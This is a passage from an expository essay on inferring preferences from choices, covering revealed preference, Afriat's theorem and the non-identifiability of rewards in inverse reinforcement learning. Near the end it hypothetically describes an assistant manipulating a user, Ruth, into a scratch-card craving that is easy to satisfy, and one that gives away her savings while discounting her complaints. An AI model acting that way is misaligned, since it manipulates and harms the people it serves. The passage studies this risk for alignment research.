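Causation is harder to deal with. If preferring the long road just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she prefers it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that we can explain a single event by showing how it fits into a wider pattern. The economist Ian Little had a similar idea in 1949, in a remark that Thoma quotes: "The terrain of England really is explained by a map of England." Fitting a choice into a pattern does explain it, but doesn't show how the pattern would change if its underlying causes changed.

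Other philosophers have tried to show that patterns of choice can be causes after all, but their attempt fails. They start from the idea that one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Imagine a woman who picks coffee over tea, and who also picks a coin toss that might win her a coffee over one that might win her a tea. If somebody jogs her arm so that her hand lands on the tea, whatever made her want coffee is still there, so she will presumably still pick the coffee toss. Her choices go together because they share a cause that isn't itself a choice.

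Vredenburgh (2024), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, argues more modestly and more convincingly that behavioral preferences can provide causal explanations under certain conditions, such as when many different mechanisms could underlie the same preference, or when the environment is an important cause of the behavior. A fuel tax seems to be an example. Drivers may cut their mileage for many different reasons, and an economist can show that the tax caused the drop without knowing any of them. It is less clear how this helps when two people in the same surroundings act differently because they expect different things of their neighbors. A behaviorist can count those expectations as part of the surroundings, but they are mental states, which the behavioral account was meant to avoid.

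Thoma argues against mentalism using an example from her own breakfasts. One morning she drinks coffee because she prefers the taste, and the next she drinks tea because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No fixed ranking of coffee and tea fits both choices, so an economist has to rank much more detailed options, such as coffee on a day without a meeting when there is enough left for the flatmate. Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes toward options this detailed, as opposed to simpler attitudes like liking coffee or wanting to stay calm. She therefore thinks it simpler to read the detailed preferences in the model as descriptions of what someone would choose.

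A mentalist can reply that a preference needn't be a single conscious thought. If something in Thoma reliably leads her to choose coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before meetings, that mechanism functions as a preference, even if she has never considered the detailed options. A different mechanism could play the same role in a pigeon, so mentalism can be as general as behaviorism. This defeats the claim that behaviorism is the only workable view. Thoma's example is still a good warning against treating a fitted utility function as a description of someone's actual thoughts.

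If the flatmate only ever saw Thoma on days without meetings, a ranking with coffee always first would fit everything he had seen. Thoma can say that this ranking is wrong, because her notion of preference includes what people would choose in other circumstances. But behaviorists then face the question of what makes it true, on a quiet Sunday, that she would choose tea before a meeting. Presumably it is something about her on that Sunday.

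### Preferences as dispositions

Francesco Guala, in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causal bases, rather than mental states or patterns in choices. Fragility is also a disposition with different causal bases. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and a glass and a dried leaf are fragile for different physical reasons. Likewise, a preference could rest on one mechanism in a person, another in an animal, and voting rules in a committee. Guala thinks this explains why economists are reluctant to commit to a view of what preferences are.

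In one of his examples, two neighbors decline to give money for a Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to contribute and is sorry the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs. A list of donations would show no difference between them, but Tony would probably give if he thought others would, and Vince wouldn't. Tony's regret is evidence of his willingness to give if others do, though the regret isn't a choice.

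On a dispositional view, a valid model must correctly predict how a person's choices would change with her beliefs and circumstances. This requires more than fitting her past choices but less than describing her psychology correctly, and it is probably enough for forecasting.

### Consistent choices that mislead

In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish *behavioral preferences* from *mental preferences*. A person's behavioral preferences are the ranking that her choices fit. Her mental preferences are her attitudes toward the options, and she can have them about things she will never choose between, such as the seasons. Standard economics assumes the two are identical, but Rubinstein and Salant see no reason to assume this in advance.

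In one of their examples, a decision maker receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, stacked in alphabetical order. She picks A without reading either file because she prefers whichever is on top. An observer wrongly concludes that she thinks A is the better candidate. If she hired this way all year, her choices would be perfectly consistent, and a model that ranked candidates alphabetically would predict every one. But the model would contain no information about whom she thought good at the job. Shuffling the files would expose the error, but an observer who saw only the names of the candidates and the winners would have no reason to try it.

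Their more extreme case is a man who always does what makes him least happy, perhaps because he follows a bad rule of thumb. Suppose a walk would give him 8 points on a perfect measure of happiness, a film 5 and an evening of work 2. He works, and if there is no work to do, he watches the film. His choices pass every test of consistency, but the ranking they reveal is the reverse of his real one. Few people choose this way in everything, but Adam does something like it when he shops for kitchenware.

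### Acting in someone's interest

An assistant that learned only from this man's choices would keep his evenings free for work. If his preferences are nothing more than the pattern in his choices, it would be serving them perfectly. A behaviorist might tell the assistant to count only choices made with good information and a clear head. But the reason to trust those choices more is that they are a better guide to what he wants or what is good for him, and that reason doesn't come from the pattern alone.

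Gul and Pesendorfer avoid most of this trouble because they are skeptical of nearly all welfare judgments. According to Dietrich and List, they make an exception for *Pareto efficiency* as judged by revealed preferences. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Rubinstein and Salant show that even this judgment requires more than choices. Suppose two colleagues each pick a calendar app. Both would most like to share app A, would next prefer to share app B, and would least like to use different apps. If they both have B, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay with it. Their choices can show that each wants to match the other, but not that both would rather be on A, because neither controls what the other does. An assistant with access only to their choices couldn't tell that they were stuck with the worse app, though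 it could find out by asking them.

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) favors mentalism for describing people but argues that normative uses of decision theory require the behaviorist interpretation. However, his subject is how people ought to choose, not whether their choices do them good. A consistency requirement wouldn't help someone who consistently chooses what is worst for him.

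Treating preferences as dispositions would help the assistant better predict what people would do if they learned something new. But it wouldn't determine which dispositions the assistant should serve, and Adam's compulsion is also a disposition.

If preferences are mental states, as mentalists hold, an assistant can predict someone's choices perfectly and still be wrong about her preferences, so its designers need evidence beyond her choices. Even a correct reading of her preferences may not show what is good for her. In Hausman's sense of the word, Sen's dinner guest prefers the medium apple to the large one, because his ranking takes politeness into account. An assistant designed to serve his preferences would let him take the medium apple, while one designed for his enjoyment might put out two large apples so that he could have one without being rude.

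## How much do choices reveal about a person who chooses well?

Under ideal conditions for inferring preferences from choices, a person has settled preferences, knows every option and what it leads to, and turns her preferences into choices by a rule the observer knows. The observer can watch her for as long as he likes. Real people hold false beliefs and make mistakes, but a method that fails even under ideal conditions is unlikely to do better with them. Under these conditions, purchases can reveal a nearly complete ranking of shopping baskets, but sequences of actions reveal much less about what someone values.

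### Shopping baskets

The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time, so it misses some inconsistencies. A shopper might reveal a preference for A over B one week, for B over C the next, and for C over A the week after. No two of these choices conflict, but no ranking fits all three. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such cycles of any length, except when the shopper never passed up a strictly cheaper basket in the cycle, because she might then be indifferent. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the work of checking for cycles grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so a thousand purchases take roughly a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

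In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this test is all there is to check. As *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states his theorem, three claims about a finite list of purchases are equivalent:

- some utility function explains them, and under it every basket has a slightly better one nearby;
- they satisfy the generalized axiom;
- a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains them, where concave means roughly that each further helping adds no more than the one before.

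The condition about better baskets nearby excludes a shopper who is indifferent to everything, since any purchases at all would fit her.

The proof constructs a utility function from the purchases. It gives each purchase *t* a utility number *u* and a positive weight λ, and defines

$$U(x)=\min_t\,\left[\,u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\,\right]$$

Here *p* stands for the prices that week, and *x* with the subscript *t* stands for the basket she bought. The product is how much more basket *x* would have cost her. If the purchases satisfy the axiom, there are numbers for which each basket she bought scores at least as high as anything else she could have afforded.

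The shopper bought basket A (four packets of coffee and two of tea) when coffee cost €2 and tea €1, and basket B (two packets of coffee and four of tea) after coffee rose to €3. If *c* and *t* are the numbers of packets of coffee and tea, one function that fits these purchases is the smaller of 2*c* + *t* − 8 and 3*c* + *t* − 10, which gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0. Halving the second expression produces a different function that also fits both purchases and leaves both scores unchanged.

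Basket C, two packets of coffee and seven of tea, scores 3 under the first function, which puts it above A, and 1.5 under the second, which puts it below. C would have cost €11 in the first week and €13 in the second, and she spent only €10 each time, so neither purchase shows how she ranks C against A.

More purchases at other prices would narrow the possibilities. *Recovering utility* (2023) proves this for choices among gambles with money prizes. An analyst runs a suitable series of growing experiments and, after each one, picks any ranking that fits the choices so far, has no sudden jumps, and never treats more money as worse. These picks will converge on the true ranking. The theorem assumes that a true ranking exists, so it can't be used to test whether one does.

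The scores only rank the baskets. Cubing every score would leave the ranking unchanged, and the new function would fit every purchase equally well. So a basket that scores 2 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 1.

Passing the test may also show very little. If prices never changed and only the shopper's budget grew, she would pass by spending the whole budget each time, even if she chose her baskets at random. In engineering, *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) uses the theorem to test whether a radar is maximizing a utility function, and notes that a whole set of functions will fit. Hardly anyone would conclude that a radar wants something because its behavior is consistent enough to pass.

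### When choices have consequences

Some choices also affect what a person can do next. The person may then choose an action because they enjoy it or because they want what it leads to, and an observer has to separate these two reasons. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the main difficulty to this ambiguity. Choices depend on Q, which is an action's immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows.

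Economists met the same difficulty in *dynamic discrete choice*, their method for inferring preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust show that its standard model is mathematically equivalent to a leading form of IRL. Economists attribute the randomness in a person's choices to private reasons, while this form of IRL gives her a bonus for behaving unpredictably. If the private reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, the bonus exactly equals their average contribution to her reward.

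People need a stronger reason to make a choice they rarely make. The commuter, for example, takes the long road on 88% of mornings. With σ at 1, her private reasons for taking the short road average 2.13 points on the mornings when she takes it, while her private reasons for taking the long road average 0.13 points on the mornings when she takes that one. Economists mostly use the method to forecast the effects of new policies, and computer scientists mostly use it to train machines. But because the equations are the same, neither field can identify a reward that the other can't.

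### Rewards that explain anything

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and recognized that many rewards would make the same behavior optimal, a problem they called *degeneracy*. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for every action in every situation. Someone who values nothing has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so whatever she does is optimal. The basic IRL problem allows this reward, although Afriat's theorem excludes a shopper who is indifferent to everything.

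Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but the other candidates fit the data equally well. Observing more people doesn't remove the problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study demonstrators who each fall short of the best policy by no more than a known amount. Each added demonstrator can rule out more rewards and never restores any already ruled out. But a reward that assigns the same value to everything always remains, and software may return it because of how it breaks ties.

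The softmax rule does get rid of the zero reward in most cases. If someone valued all actions equally, she would take them equally often, and most people don't. However, it leaves a large family of other candidates, which come from *potential-based shaping*. Take any true reward *r*, give every state *s* an arbitrary number *h*(*s*), and define

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]-h(s)$$

where β is the discount factor and *s′* is the state that the action leads to. The new reward produces exactly the same behavior as the old one.

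When she moves to a state *s′*, she receives an extra reward for arriving, worth β*h*(*s′*) at the time she sets out. When she next acts, she loses *h*(*s′*). Because that loss comes one step later, it is also discounted to β*h*(*s′*), so it cancels the gain. Over a lifetime, only −*h* of her starting state remains. This is the same for every plan, so it can't affect which plan she picks.

Cao and colleagues prove that these are the only rewards that fit, provided the observer knows σ and a reward depends only on the state and the action. They also note that with *n* states and *k* actions in each, there are *nk* rewards to find. Observing behavior gives only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves *n* numbers free, one for each state.

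### A trip to the gym

Suppose Nora is either at Home or at the Gym, and β is 0.9. At Home, staying gives her a reward of 0 and setting off for the gym gives her a reward of −1. At the Gym, staying and leaving both give her a reward of 1. Let *h*(Home) be 0 and *h*(Gym) be 10.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at Home | 0 | 0 |
| Set off for the gym | −1 | 8 |
| Stay at the Gym | 1 | 0 |
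| Leave the Gym | 1 | −9 |

The 8 is −1 + 0.9 × 10, and the −9 is 1 + 0 − 10. These rewards describe very different people. Under the true reward, Nora puts up with the journey because she likes the gym, while under the shaped reward she loves setting off, gets nothing out of being at the gym and hates to leave.

Both would behave the same way. Under either reward, setting off from Home is worth 8 points in total, and staying for one more step before setting off is worth 7.2. At the Gym, staying is worth 1.8 points more than leaving under both. If σ is 1 and we assume in the softmax rule that her later choices are perfect, then under either reward she sets off 69% of the time at Home and stays 86% of the time at the Gym, so no amount of observation would tell the two apart.

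One choice of *h* makes the problem especially plain. With σ at 1, setting *h* equal to the value of each state turns the reward into the logarithm of the policy:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

For the commuter who takes the long road 88% of the time, this gives −0.13 for the long road and −2.13 for the short one. These values fit her choices perfectly, because raising *e* to these powers gives back the 88% and 12% that the observer started with, but they explain nothing, because they record only that she values an action more the more often she takes it. This method also treats her as giving no weight to the future. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods tacitly treat people as shortsighted in this way.

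*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this recipe works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. It would find a perfectly fitting reward function even for someone who decided everything by rolling loaded dice. Afriat's test is stricter in one respect because a shopper can fail it. If an observer places no limits on the reward, no behavior in a single environment can refute the softmax model, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right.

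The empty reward, like any shaped reward, still correctly measures how much better one plan is than another, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. If Nora starts at the Gym, staying there forever is worth 10 points under her true reward, and going home for good is worth 1. Under the shaped reward, the totals are 0 and −9, so the difference is 9 in both cases.

### Why mistakes help the observer

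How much ambiguity remains depends on the behavioral model. Skalse and Abate work this out for three common models, two of which are versions of the softmax rule. Under those two, all the rewards that fit the behavior rank all possible policies in the same order, so the ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the observer learned the reward.

In the third model, the person always acts optimally, and her choices reveal less about her preferences. Suppose three roads lead to work and a commuter always takes the best one. Her choices show which road is best, but not how she ranks the other two. If she made mistakes at the rate the softmax rule predicts, she would take the second-best road more often than the worst, and the frequencies would reveal her ranking.

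If two roads are equally good and she uses both, the observer can work out all of her best policies. If she always takes the same one, he can't tell whether the other is just as good, so the set of best policies remains ambiguous. Skalse and Abate's positive results for the softmax versions require the observer to have exactly the right rule, apart from the amount of randomness, which is a demanding assumption outside these ideal conditions.

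### When the bus breaks down

An observer often wants to predict what someone would do, or work out what they should do, after something changes. Suppose the bus breaks down, so that setting off leads Nora back Home. Under the true reward she should stay, since she loses a point with each attempt. Under the shaped reward, setting off still gives her 8 points, so she should keep trying forever. An assistant that had learned the shaped reward would keep sending her out, for a total true loss of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 points.

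The 8 points are partly a reward for arriving at the Gym, and she no longer arrives. The observer could fix this by attaching the reward to the outcome as well as the action, but only if he knew the reward for setting off and ending up at Home. If it were −1, and the reward for setting off and arriving were 8, she would rightly stay on the sofa. He has never seen her set off and end up at Home, so nothing in her behavior shows that the reward is −1 rather than 8 or 80. Skalse and Abate count this as a second kind of ambiguity. Rewards can move freely among the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same, and an outcome that never happens doesn't count toward the average.

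They prove that for all three models, changing the consequences of a single action, however slightly, can be enough to make the learned reward useless. Among the rewards that fit the old behavior, some are as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. Nora's case shows how this can happen. Let *h*(Gym) be 1,000 instead of 10. The reward is now 899 for setting off, −99 for staying at the Gym and −999 for leaving it, and all her old behavior still fits. Then suppose that one bus in a hundred breaks down. Nora still gets the full reward for arriving each time she sets off, but when the bus breaks down, none of it is later subtracted, which leaves her nine points ahead on average. The best plan under this reward is to leave the Gym in order to set off for it again, whereas the true Nora would still go there and stay.

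A sensible analyst would reject rewards of 899 and −999 for someone choosing between a sofa and a gym. He would do so because of what he thinks people are like, since those rewards fit her choices exactly. The theorem concerns the worst case, and most rewards that anyone would take seriously are less fragile.

A change in patience causes the same problem. If β fell to 0.4, all the future sessions that a trip makes possible would be worth only 0.67 points to the true Nora on the day she set off. That is less than the points she loses by making the trip, so she would stay at Home. Under the shaped reward, she would still go for the 8 points.

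### Fixing the reward with an assumption

Choices leave one number per state undetermined, so knowing the reward for one action in each state is enough to determine the rest. Economists call that action an *anchor* action. If the observer knows that Nora's reward is 0 for staying at Home and 1 for leaving the Gym, then *h* must be zero in both states, and only the true reward remains possible.

He often doesn't know the anchor's true value and sets it to zero by convention. If he assumed that leaving the Gym had a reward of 0, the trip there would appear to have a reward of −0.1 points instead of −1. If he assumed a reward of −1 for leaving, because people hate to stop exercising, setting off would appear to have a reward of 0.8. He would then advise her to keep setting off when the bus was broken. All three versions fit her behavior equally well, so he can't use the fit to tell which is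 right. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous".

A study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people reading serialized fiction sets the value of quitting at zero and measures the value of everything else relative to that. It finds that publishers would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and giving away the weaker ones. Zero is a reasonable value for having nothing more to do with a story, but the model also assumes that quitting is as painless at a cliffhanger as after a dull chapter. If readers hate to stop at a cliffhanger, the model will count their reluctance as enjoyment of the next episode. The sales forecast might still be accurate, but this error would invalidate a claim about how much the readers enjoyed themselves.

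*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows the observer to use the average reward in each state as the anchor instead of a single action. For example, the observer could set that average using records of how patients fared under standard care. This assumption is better founded if the recorded outcomes measure what the patients or doctors care about, but it relies on information other than choices.

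Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state someone is in. In an experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, Fu and colleagues (2018) used two methods to train a simulated four-legged ant, then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with the method that didn't try to separate the reward from the ant's surroundings, but learned to crawl with the one that separated them. Fu's team proved that this second method recovers the true reward if rewards depend only on the state and the outcome of each action is certain.

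In Nora's case the assumption would be wrong, because she dislikes the trip itself. The observer could detect this by comparing two of her preferences. If only her location mattered, she would prefer setting off from Home to staying there by exactly as much as she prefers staying at the Gym to leaving it. The gaps inferred from her behavior are 0.8 for the first preference and 1.8 for the second.

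### Watching someone in two environments

The observer can also watch the same person under different conditions. When the bus is broken, both of Nora's options leave her at Home, so her choice depends only on their immediate rewards. With σ still at 1, the true Nora sets off 27% of the time, while the shaped Nora almost always does. An observer who sees her set off 27% of the time learns that the immediate reward for setting off is one point lower than for staying.

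He can then return to the ordinary days, when setting off is worth 0.8 points more than staying. The trip subtracts 1 point, so being at the Gym must add 1.8 after discounting. The discount factor is 0.9, so being at the Gym is worth 1.8 / 0.9 = 2 points more than being at Home. He can work out the remaining rewards in the same way, except for a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove a general result for a person assumed to have the same reward in two environments. If the environments differ enough in what actions lead to, or in the discount factor, at most one reward fits the person's choices in both, apart from a constant. There may be no such reward, so the choices can contradict the model. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out exactly how the two environments must differ. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability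 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experimenter who can design environments at will needs only a few.

Even if a person chooses well, an observer can never infer the overall level of her utility from her choices, because adding the same constant to the utility of every option wouldn't change what she chooses. Comparisons can't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores for the same reason. So the observer can learn that she likes the gym better than her sofa, but not whether she enjoys either.

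Researchers can rarely redesign people's environments outside a laboratory. If they wait for an environment to change on its own, they have to assume that people's preferences stay the same. The London Underground strike changed the results of commuters' route choices for two days, but it also taught some of them about new routes, so a change in their behavior afterwards can't be attributed to their preferences alone.

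The environments also have to differ enough. Cao and colleagues warn that when they are nearly alike, small errors in estimating behavior cause large errors in the inferred reward. If one bus in a hundred broke down instead of all of them, the true Nora would set off on 69.0% of occasions and the shaped Nora, with *h*(Gym) at 10, on 69.2%. An observer would need more than 200,000 occasions to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. This problem arises only because real observers have limited data.

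A deadline can substitute for a second environment. Suppose Nora is moving abroad on Saturday, and where she spends Friday evening makes no difference to her life afterwards. On Friday she has no later visits to consider, so her choice at Home shows how much she dislikes the trip itself. On Thursday she still has one evening ahead, so her choice also shows how much she values spending that evening at the Gym. Cao and colleagues, extending earlier work, show when this reasoning recovers the whole reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same throughout, and the observer must know what value, if any, she places on the final state. He also needs to observe many people like Nora, or many departures, because each deadline comes only once.

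### Questions that don't need the true reward

Some forecasts are correct even though the reward is ambiguous. Rawat and Rust quote Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who describe their results on this as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism". Safe uses include comparing plans in an unchanged environment and forecasting the effect of a known bonus.

Suppose the city gives Nora half a point each time she sets off. Her true reward for setting off rises from −1 to −0.5, and the shaped reward rises from 8 to 8.5. Under both rewards, the advantage of setting off over staying at Home rises from 0.8 to 0.85 points, and she sets off on 70% of occasions instead of 69%. The observer can predict this change correctly without knowing which reward is the true one.

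But he has to describe the bonus as half a point, although it also halves the cost of the trip. If he modeled it as halving the payoff from setting off, the true reward would again give 70%. Under the shaped reward, the payoff would fall from 8 to 4, and he would predict that the bonus made her go less often, only 60% of the time.

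## Can preferences be separated from mistakes and false beliefs?

In a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin, mixes it with tonic and drinks it. An observer who knew the bottle held petrol, and assumed that the man knew too, would conclude that he likes petrol. The same behavior would also fit a man who hates gin and thinks the bottle holds water, or one who wants to poison himself and knows it holds petrol.

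Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, thinks economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Berneman sets out the main argument in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*. Choices depend on both preferences and beliefs, so any set of choices is consistent with any set of preferences, given suitable beliefs. Hausman sees little difficulty in inferring a person's preferences when the observer already knows that person's beliefs, but in that case the choice alone hasn't revealed the preferences.

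Berneman doubts that even knowing a person's beliefs is enough to infer her preferences from her choices. An investor may want the highest return, believe that soybean funds will earn more than a US mutual fund, and still buy the mutual fund because of a slip or an emotion. Someone who knew her belief and saw the purchase would conclude that she likes low returns. If the slip were instead taken to show what she really believed, nobody could find out her beliefs before she chose, so they would not help interpret the choice.

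### When the observer has to guess the beliefs

Nora, from the earlier example, loses a point by setting off for the gym but values being there two points more than being at home. If the bus runs perfectly but she thinks it has broken down for good, she sets off on only 27% of occasions when σ is 1. An observer who knows about the lost point, and assumes she knows the bus is running, would have to infer that she values being at the gym no more than being at home.

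More observation of this kind won't help him, because he can learn only two numbers from Nora's behavior. Those were already too few to determine her four rewards, and now he also needs her four beliefs about where each action leads. Rawat and Rust count the same way for the general case and conclude that rewards and beliefs can't both be recovered without further restrictions. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it was plainly false of the London commuters whom the Tube map had misled.

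If the observer knows the reward, he can infer the beliefs instead. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether professionals serve to the receiver's left, right or body. In equilibrium, every serve strategy would give the server the same chance of winning the game. The paper rejects this, and for most elite servers it computes a strategy that would win significantly more often. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper can also identify what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. This is possible because a server can reasonably be assumed to get 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and because the paper restricts the form the beliefs can take.

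Tennis is a good case for inference because it has a clear measure of success, which most of life lacks. Even so, the economists have to assume that servers choose well given their beliefs. A server who knows the odds perfectly but can't break a habit might serve exactly like one who has the odds wrong.

### A person as a reward and a planner

False beliefs, habits and slips are all ways of failing to get what one wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put everything of this sort into one component, the *planner*. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and turns it into a policy π:

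$$p(R)=\pi$$

They then make the observer's task as easy as they can. He knows the environment and the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, so he has nothing more to learn by watching. He must split that policy into a planner and a reward.

Their first theorem is that any reward fits any policy. The one-line proof, which they call trivial, is that for any policy there is a planner that produces it no matter what reward the planner receives.

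Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that if a person's reward could be anything, an assistant has no safe course of action. They measure this by *regret*, the most reward the person could have had minus the reward she got. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward for which the regret is at least half the largest possible.

Suppose Ruth buys a lottery ticket every Saturday. The table gives five explanations, the first of which is what a friend might say.

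| What Ruth values | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Money | Does what she expects to pay best, but greatly overrates her chance of winning |
| Nothing | Buys a ticket on Saturdays whatever she values |
| Buying the ticket, for its own sake | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not buying the ticket | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Losing money | Does what someone with the opposite aim and inflated hopes would do |

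The second, third and fourth rows are the *degenerate* pairs. The second row pairs an indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The third pairs a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever Ruth does and 0 for anything else. The fourth reverses both the planner and the reward of the third. The last row reverses both the planner and the reward in the friend's explanation, and the two reversals cancel out.

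Observing Ruth in a new situation wouldn't separate the explanations. If the ticket price doubled and she stopped buying, then under the greedy explanation she would get a point for not buying at that price. Observing Nora with and without a working bus did determine her reward, up to a constant, but only because the observer knew the rule she used to choose.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

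When many explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference need not favor the friend's explanation of Ruth over the silly ones.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the simplest pair that fits Ruth is a million characters long. One short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns this into a program for her policy. Another, to ignore the reward and follow this policy, turns the policy into the indifferent pair. The greedy pair needs only an instruction to give a point to whatever the policy does and then pick the action with the most points. If each instruction takes 100 characters, the degenerate pairs are at most a few hundred characters longer than the simplest pair. Reversing the friend's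 explanation adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

So preferring simpler explanations can't exclude the degenerate pairs. Whether it would favor them depends on how complicated the sensible explanation is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complicated. Fully describing someone's biases takes a great many numbers. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the effect's strength for each product and each person. If the conjecture is false, the sensible and degenerate explanations are about equally simple, so the observer still has no reason to choose the sensible one.

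Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't either, since a reward of zero is as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a new pair could treat Ruth as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

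The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the friend's explanation is the single character 0 and every competing explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to flip a sign or find the largest of several numbers. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

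A critic might answer that the right language for describing people has short words for hoping, wanting and making a mistake. The friend's explanation might then be the shortest, but the others would be longer only by the few instructions needed to build them from it. Defining these words would also require deciding what counts as a mistake, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

### Assumptions that behavior can't supply

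Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as roughly rational that the observer can't deduce from behavior. For example, the observer might assume that people seldom aim to fail, or that someone who calls a purchase a mistake an hour later is usually right. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this need for assumptions to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

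People regularly judge each other's aims and errors, and they often agree. Ruth's neighbors might argue about whether she wants the money or the excitement, but none of them would say that she is trying to avoid lottery tickets. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Because the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behavior. Developers could try to find these assumptions and build them into software.

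The agreement has limits. A psychologist found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An assistant that relied on users' judgments of their own mistakes could therefore get different answers depending on which arguments they had just heard.

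Observers can also look for evidence inside the person. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and call because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and call because his confidence convinces her that he will. If Alice were a program, an observer could check its code to see whether it computed the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

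This goes beyond what her policy shows, but it requires confidence that a variable labeled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, and nothing in a brain carries a label. In practice, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. That probably works, because we already assume that people who know the cards and still make losing plays mean to lose.

Another approach treats biases as a sensible use of limited brainpower. On a *resource-rational* model, people maximize reward minus a penalty for mental effort, so a commuter may stick to a familiar road because comparing routes is tiring. This would narrow the range of planners considerably. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that it could in theory explain many biases, perhaps as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They object that it seems extremely difficult to carry out and assumes that human goals are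 roughly the same as evolution's. Nobody observes the size of the penalty, either. An observer who sets it high enough can explain almost any failure to switch roads as a sensible way to save effort, while one who sets it at zero would infer from the same behavior that the commuter prefers the old road.

### How this differs from ordinary underdetermination

Every set of data fits more than one theory, but the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe for preferences is worse than usual. In most sciences, rival theories eventually predict different observations, and simplicity helps us choose between them until then. The explanations of Ruth's behavior make the same predictions about everything she would ever do, and simplicity doesn't help us choose.

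The five theories have the same implications for choice, but the differences between them matter once somebody acts on one. An assistant that accepted the first row would protect Ruth's savings, and one that accepted the last row would give them away. She would complain, but under the last row her complaint is expected and counts as another of her mistakes. A strict behaviorist would say that the five are one theory written in five ways, which is a reasonable view for someone who only wants to forecast lottery sales.

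The problem gets worse if the assistant can change how Ruth behaves. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 points to her. Manipulating her into craving scratch cards would be worth 2,000 points if the craving counts as what she really wants, and 9 if it doesn't. If the assistant thinks there is just a 1% chance that the craving counts, it expects about 29 points from manipulating her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can happen in general, because the assistant can choose a craving that is easy to satisfy.

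However, the theorem uses only behavior and simplicity, and leaves out most of what we know about people, including biology and evidence about how wants develop. Almost everyone would agree that Ruth isn't an indifferent machine with a fixed schedule, and a very weak assumption is enough to rule that out. It is harder to choose between two sensible explanations. Ruth may overrate her chance of winning, or she may know the odds and enjoy a week of daydreaming for the price of a ticket. Telling her the odds would help in the first case but only spoil her fun in the second. Weak assumptions about human nature don't settle which explanation is right, and her neighbors may well disagree about it.

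### Which errors do little harm

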